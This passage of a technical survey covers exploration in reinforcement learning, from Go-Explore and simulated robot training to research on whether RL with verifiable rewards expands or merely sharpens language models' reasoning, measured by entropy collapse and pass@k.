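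Go-Explore separates returning to known states from exploring from them. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached, together with the actions that led to each. It picks a state from the archive, returns there without any random actions, explores from there, and adds any new states it finds. To keep the archive manageable, it groups similar states into *cells*. In the simplest version, a cell is the game screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey.

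Returning is easy because a game simulator can save its internal state and reload it, so the algorithm doesn't have to replay the route. After returning, it explores with random actions alone. In the later version, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), it takes 100 random actions at a time and repeats the previous action with a probability of 95%. Dabney and colleagues added the same kind of persistent noise to epsilon-greedy.

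### What returning to stored states achieved

The exploration phase produces a list of actions, which would fail as soon as the game behaved slightly differently. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase that turns its best recordings into a reliable policy. This phase adapts the method of *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), which trains PPO from starting points along a recorded game, first near the end and then progressively earlier. The policy learns backward from the end, as in the twenty-choice task with many starting states.

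That earlier work had used a human's recording and needed careful tuning of the entropy bonus. The agent made too many mistakes to finish the game if its actions were too random, and it stopped learning if they were too predictable. The method failed on Gravitar and Pitfall!, so having a known solution does not guarantee that the agent will learn.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested both phases on eleven Atari games that researchers considered hard to explore or on which earlier algorithms had not matched humans. The final policies beat the average human on all eleven, with actions repeated at random during play. They averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the earlier best was 11,618, and 6,954 on Pitfall!, where no earlier algorithm had scored any points under these conditions. When the cells recorded the player's room, position and keys instead of a shrunken screen, the average on Montezuma's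 Revenge rose to about 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

A task with a simulated robot arm tested the explanation more cleanly. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earned a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. Plain PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A method with a count-based bonus also found none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore to identify new states and 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found a way to put the object on each of the four shelves, and its final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Since the cells were the same, the difference comes from how each method used them. The agent with the bonus got bonus rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment.

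Go-Explore could save and load the simulator during exploration, so its scores on the games are not directly comparable with those of PPO and RND. Researchers disagree about whether such a comparison is fair.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore also built a version that returns to cells by its own actions. They used PPO to train a policy to follow the best known sequence of cells to a chosen cell. They also trained it to imitate its own successes, because early successes were too rare for PPO alone to learn from. With cells based on room and position, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!. These scores are far below those of the version that loads saved simulator states (1.7 million and about 103,000), but well above those of earlier algorithms and the average human. They were still rising when training ended. During the explore step, the policy also discovered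 over four times as many new cells as random actions did.

Like PC-PG, the policy-based version is an on-policy learner that keeps a record of where it has been. It lacks PC-PG's guarantee, and it represents states with game-specific cells designed by hand.

### Simulated robots in 2025 and 2026

Most simulated robot tasks reward the robot at every step, for example for moving at the requested speed, so PPO's own noise is often enough to learn them. Recent work on such tasks mainly tries to find good behaviour faster. *Where-to-Learn* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that can calculate how a small change in an action would change the robot's movement and reward.

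In each round, their method copies the current policy and improves the copy with a few gradient steps calculated through the simulator, usually looking four to eight steps ahead. The copy then controls half of the simulated robots, and PPO learns from the data from both halves. The method then discards the copy, because gradients through a simulator can be misleading when the robot makes or breaks contact with the ground.

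The new method was compared with PPO plus an entropy bonus and PPO plus RND on eight tasks, with five trials each. It learned faster on most of them. On PointMass, PPO's performance collapsed while the new method's stayed stable. RND was best on a task in which a four-legged robot must get up after a fall, probably because the many sudden contacts spoil the gradients. On a two-legged robot, the new method learned almost twice as fast as PPO and reached a similar final return, and its policy also worked on the real robot.

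Chang and colleagues tuned their method for each task but gave its PPO part the same settings as the baseline, so the comparison somewhat favours their method. They also count simulator steps rather than computing time, and their method may take longer to run than PPO on tasks with many contacts.

This kind of guidance makes the search more efficient, but the search is still local. If the reward lies beyond the few steps the gradient covers, the copy has only the learned value estimate to guide it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do no better than ordinary PPO early in training when rewards are very sparse.

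For tasks with several stages, such as grasping and then inserting an object, other groups change where episodes start. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains PPO from many different starting states in a simulator, with one simple reward function for all tasks. With more varied starting states, adding parallel simulations made learning faster and more stable. This matches the theory on broad start distributions, and the method likewise requires control over where episodes begin. It also uses state-dependent noise that persists over time, so the robot can explore differently while reaching and while inserting.

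*Trajectory First* (2025) instead searches over whole movements, represented as smooth curves, before training any policy. This search can jump between quite different solutions, such as pushing a box from one side or the other, which small perturbations of single actions rarely do. In its experiments, exploration was a main limit on earlier methods that try to learn several different solutions to one manipulation task.

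PPO can stall on such tasks for reasons other than poor exploration. On the peg-insertion task, *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (October 2026) traces the plateau to PPO's value estimate, which rates states rather than the robot's actions. The paper leaves open what learning signal would be enough to drive exploration in long tasks with sparse informative rewards.

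## Measurements on language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on text needs a pretrained model to start from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that picks every token at random writes any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A model pretrained on human text writes sensible answers from the first step, and some of them are correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The model got 9.9% right on a single attempt.

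Starting from a pretrained model also narrows the search. Yue and colleagues argue that a response unlike those the pretrained model usually gives is probably nonsense, so it gets no reward and training makes it even rarer. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is.

In nearly all the studies below, a program checks the final answer or runs the model's code, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

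### Problems that no sample solves

If every response in a GRPO group fails, none is above or below the group's average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples 16 responses per group. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so the first success takes 63 groups on average. GRPO usually divides each response's reward minus the group average by the group's standard deviation, which gives the success a large advantage of +3.9, against −0.26 for each of the 15 failures. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the same formula to show how quickly the difficulty fades as the model improves.

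| Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 16 fail | Average number of groups until a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 85% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 625 |

Training runs rarely sample a problem that often. Yue and colleagues trained on their 2,000 problems for up to 450 steps, with 128 problems per batch and 8 responses to each. At one batch per step, that is about 230 attempts per problem. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 21% chance of being solved even once in the whole run, unless training on other problems raises that rate first.

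Such problems are common in training sets. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, and that most of these problems gave no signal throughout training. *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that after sufficient GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 8.8% of the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 22.0% of those in MATH, a harder set.

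A model can fail every attempt in a group and still be able to solve the problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem with a 5% success rate. The model fails all 8 attempts about two times in three, but would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Even 64 failures are inconclusive, because a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time.

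### Entropy collapse

Training also reduces the variety of a model's attempts on problems it sometimes solves. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, and tracked the average entropy of the next-token choice. Without a term in the training objective to preserve it, entropy dropped sharply and then slowly approached zero, a pattern known as *entropy collapse*. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

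Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple formula in these experiments:

$$R=b-a\,e^{H}$$

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy followed the formula b − a·e^H, where H is the policy's entropy and e^H is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model chooses. Accuracy therefore rose in a straight line as this number fell towards 1. They fitted *a* and *b* to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. At zero entropy, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of b − a. Three training algorithms produced the same curve.

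The explanation starts from how a softmax responds to small changes Δz in its logits. To first order, the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z(a)\big)$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising the logit of the most likely token by 0.1 lowers the entropy by 0.031, while raising the logit of the least likely token by 0.1 increases it by 0.015. Policy gradients raise the logits of tokens with high advantage. A pretrained model's most likely tokens are usually good ones, so most updates raise the probability of tokens that are already likely.

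The formula for accuracy does not establish that lost entropy causes the plateau. A model that learns to answer reliably has to become more certain, so entropy and accuracy could level off together because the model has little left to learn from its training problems. Cui and colleagues add that researchers who used other models or data from other policies saw different entropy patterns, so the formula may not be universal.

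Other studies try to distinguish useful certainty from harmful certainty. *Long-MDR* (2026), a study of research agents that handle long documents and images, counts a run as collapsed only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped rising. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the more severe the collapse, the worse the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers still disagree about what causes collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists earlier explanations that attribute it to PPO's clipping, the network's architecture or the training dynamics, and adds its own, that variance accumulates over long runs.

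Entropy can also rise too much. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examined runs in which the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps, and entropy rose sharply as the fall began. Suppressing updates from the tokens that raised entropy most made training more stable. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy instead fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, or from about 1.21 effective choices per token to 1.07, and the agent stopped exploring.

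### Entropy remedies and higher temperatures

Cui and colleagues report that standard entropy regularisation did not work for language models, and propose two narrower methods. *Clip-Cov* ignores the gradient from a small, randomly chosen share of the tokens that lower entropy. *KL-Cov* penalises changes to the tokens that lower it most. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds each token's entropy to its advantage, so uncertain tokens in successful responses get extra credit. The reason is that words such as "because" and "however", which direct the next step of an argument, tend to have high entropy.

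*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) changes the objective so that each response's target probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its advantage. The method stops raising a response's probability once it reaches that target. On a bandit with 50 arms and three separate groups of good arms, GRPO put nearly all its probability on a single arm, while LAD kept probability on all three groups.

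The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The first two columns come from *Recipe* (2025), a page by Cui and colleagues in the documentation of verl, the training library they used.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, tested by Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, tested by Cui and colleagues | Test by Li and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| Entropy added to the advantage | | | 38.1 |
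| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 38.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 38.5 |
| LAD | | | 40.1 |

Each group's own method did best in its own test. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov gained about two points on the smaller model in their developers' tests and about one point in Li and Li's. The gains on the 32-billion-parameter model are larger, about 15 points on each of two AIME competitions, but each competition has only 30 problems, so 15 points is four or five problems. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Li and Li found that the entropy term and Clip-Cov changed accuracy by less than half a point and that KL-Cov lowered it by three points.

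The timing of an entropy bonus may matter as well. In the Long-MDR experiments, a bonus could rescue a run after a collapse but might disrupt training if applied from the start. The Long-MDR training method waits for a collapse, returns to the last model saved before it, and resumes with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate.

Lower entropy explains only part of why the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, which on one benchmark meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. With many attempts, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Raising the temperature also helps only up to a point, because the base model's accuracy fell at temperatures above 1, where its text became less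 coherent.

### Pass@k: many attempts instead of one

That test uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large *k*. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, because problem B now takes 1,000 attempts on average instead of 100. Researchers call an improvement that is limited to small *k* *sharpening*. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls training that also raises pass@k at large *k* *expansion*.

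Yue and colleagues compared base and RL-trained models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Their own GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B show how the gap develops.

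| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the first attempt more than quadrupled on the training problems, while pass@256 fell by only three points. On the test problems, pass@256 fell by five points, and the loss grew with training. Five other algorithms gave similar results, though three of them had slightly higher pass@256 on the test problems than the base model. The narrowing in these runs was therefore modest, and the more striking result is that pass@256 did not rise.

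The trained models also solved almost no problems that the base models had missed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and a GRPO-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample from LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Because a model can guess a number, Yue and colleagues also checked by hand the reasoning behind rare correct answers. In GSM8K, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved.

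Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@k slightly, but not above the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty for diverging from the base model left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. The penalty therefore did not preserve the base model's rare successes, which is consistent with the proof by Huang and colleagues that such a penalty cannot prevent coverage collapse.

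By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to copy written solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every *k*. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, followed that model through a further stage of reinforcement learning, with 640 attempts on each of 60 AIME problems. Copying raised pass@k, but reinforcement learning did not raise it further. The set of solved problems still changed at each stage, with some gained and others lost. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 640 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 640 attempts.

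*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines problems that training seemed to fix. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose its most likely token, and it got them right after training. But the untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. Because these successes were not rare, the result explains an ordinary gain but is little evidence about hard problems. The study concludes that short training mainly improved formatting and that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

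### The case for expansion

One reply is that most experiments end too early. ProRL trained a small model for much longer than usual, with a varied mix of tasks, a controlled KL penalty and regular resets of the reference policy. It reported gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles over strong baselines. It argues that long training finds strategies that the starting model does not produce even under extensive sampling. In the table above, by contrast, more training lowered pass@256. The recipes differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the resets, although Huang and colleagues' theory supports using them.

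The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that it sharpened a model that had already been trained on written solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model. The proposed explanation is that a model that has not seen the solutions has more left to discover. However, 32 attempts is a small number, and Yue and colleagues often found that the base model overtook the trained one only with more attempts.

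Advocates of expansion can also point to problems on which the gradient was zero until someone changed how the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds teacher guidance on a small number of training problems that the model never solves. Once some responses in a group succeed, GRPO can reinforce them. This raised pass@256 more consistently than plain training did. But the teacher supplies the new idea, so this is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce a discovery than that it can make one.

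### Starting from part of a solution

EvoCoT doesn't use the teacher, but it needs the final answers. Liu and colleagues collected the training problems that a model had failed in all 8 attempts, showed it each problem with the answer, and asked it for a line of reasoning. They kept the reasoning only if the model could use it to reach the answer without being shown the answer. Training then began with the complete reasoning in the prompt and removed one step at a time from the end, until the model had only the question.

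This is the backward curriculum that worked on Montezuma's Revenge and in the twenty-choice task, except that attempts start from a partial solution instead of a saved game state. On these problems, GRPO got between 0 and 5 of 256 attempts right throughout training, while EvoCoT kept the count high. The counts are not directly comparable, because EvoCoT's attempts started with part of the reasoning. Afterwards, average accuracy on the two training sets rose from 84.6% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.2% to 89.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Llama3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B did not improve, probably because their own reasoning was too poor to learn from.

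*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead gives the model part of a reference solution, and adjusts the length of that part to keep the success rate near a target. The model finishes correctly more often when it is given a longer part, so a suitable length usually exists. The method requires a written solution to every hard problem.

### Exploring strategies instead of tokens

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither answers nor a teacher. The agent writes a short plan in plain language and then acts on it. It samples the plan at a high temperature and the rest at a lower one. In some attempts it sees an earlier plan that failed and has to criticise it and propose another. Sampling a plan first resembles deep exploration in games, where one random choice at the start governs a whole episode.

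A phone-control task shows why it matters whether the randomness is in the plan or in the individual actions. The agent had to save a note as a .txt file, which meant opening a menu of file extensions. In 16 ordinary samples, it tapped slightly different points on the file name and never opened the menu. With a different plan for each sample, it tapped several parts of the dialogue box, including the menu.

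The clearest measurements come from Qwen3-4B on 606 hard coding tasks. The untrained model solved 69% of the tasks at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts did not raise that share. After training, the average success rate per attempt was 64% with the best ordinary method and 73% with strategy-guided exploration. A 73% average requires solving at least 73% of the tasks, so the model trained with strategy-guided exploration must solve at least 24 or so tasks that the untrained model never solved. On unseen coding tasks, it succeeded 29.2% of the time, against 22.0% for GRPO.

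Szot and colleagues tested two other exploration methods on the same tasks. One added entropy to the advantage, and the other gave a random network distillation bonus for unfamiliar outputs. Both made the tokens more random, but neither got past the untrained model's 69%. Many different programs do the same thing, so more varied tokens don't necessarily lead to more varied outcomes. In a separate test on 144 harder problems with Qwen3-8B, using a high temperature for all tokens did worse than using it only for the plan.

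These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can pass the base model's ceiling, but that ceiling depends on how one samples. Szot and colleagues also found that sampling the plan at a high temperature and the rest at a lower one raised the untrained model's pass@16. The untrained model might therefore have solved some of the 24 tasks with better sampling. The method passed the ceiling with single attempts in two of four environments, and it barely helped the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 600 million parameters.

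*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. A cheap outside model suggests two concepts per problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", and about half of the attempts have one of them in the prompt. If a solution method appears once in 1,000 attempts without a hint and once in 20 with the right one, the expected number of attempts needed to find it falls fiftyfold. Training then teaches the model to use the successful methods without a hint.

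| Method | Responses per problem | Average accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | | 0.402 | |
| GRPO | 8 | 0.454 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 16 | 0.470 | 22.0 |
| GRPO | 32 | 0.487 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 64 | 0.451 | 87.6 |
| With hints | 8 | 0.489 | 9.0 |

Eight attempts with hints did as well as 32 without, and 64 plain attempts did worse than 8. Randomly chosen hints beat the highest-ranked hints, which suggests the variety of the hints helped more than their quality.

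*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) extends the approach to robots whose policies take written instructions. Varying the instruction let a robot learn tasks it had never completed before training, including some on which PPO with action noise failed within the same budget. The average success rate on three real-world manipulation tasks tripled in under an hour.

### Telling sharpening from expansion

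Both positions can be right about the same model. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, each of which the base model makes correctly 10% of the time. It produces the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each decision to 90%, the model produces the solution in 35% of attempts. The base model could already make every decision, but no practical amount of sampling would have found the solution. This requires easier problems that call for the same decisions, because the hard problem provides no gradient at first.

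The most direct measurement is the success rate on each problem before and after training, using problems outside the training set. If the average number of attempts needed falls from 10 to 2, training has sharpened an ability the model already had, whereas a fall from more than 10,000 to 3 means the model has, for practical purposes, gained a new one. Zero successes in N attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 3/N, which is 4.7% for 64 attempts and 0.15% for 2,048. Most published counts of "unsolvable" problems therefore use too few attempts to support a claim that training gave the model new abilities.

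A fair comparison should also tune the base model's prompt and temperature. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which calls the question still debated, cites evidence that a short opening cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the benefit of training for Qwen3 models. The comparison should check the reasoning as well as the final answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, and the pattern of results stayed the same. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats pass@k as a useful but imperfect measure of what a model can solve.

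A response can have low perplexity under the base model even if the base model is very unlikely to write it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a few unlikely tokens barely change it in a long response. Three tokens with a base-model probability of 1 in 1,000 each raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only 2%, but make the response a billion times less likely. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, which is therefore weaker evidence than they took it to be that the base model would have written them too. A better test would find the few tokens on which the two models disagree most, have the base model continue from the trained model's choice at each one, and measure how often it then finishes correctly.
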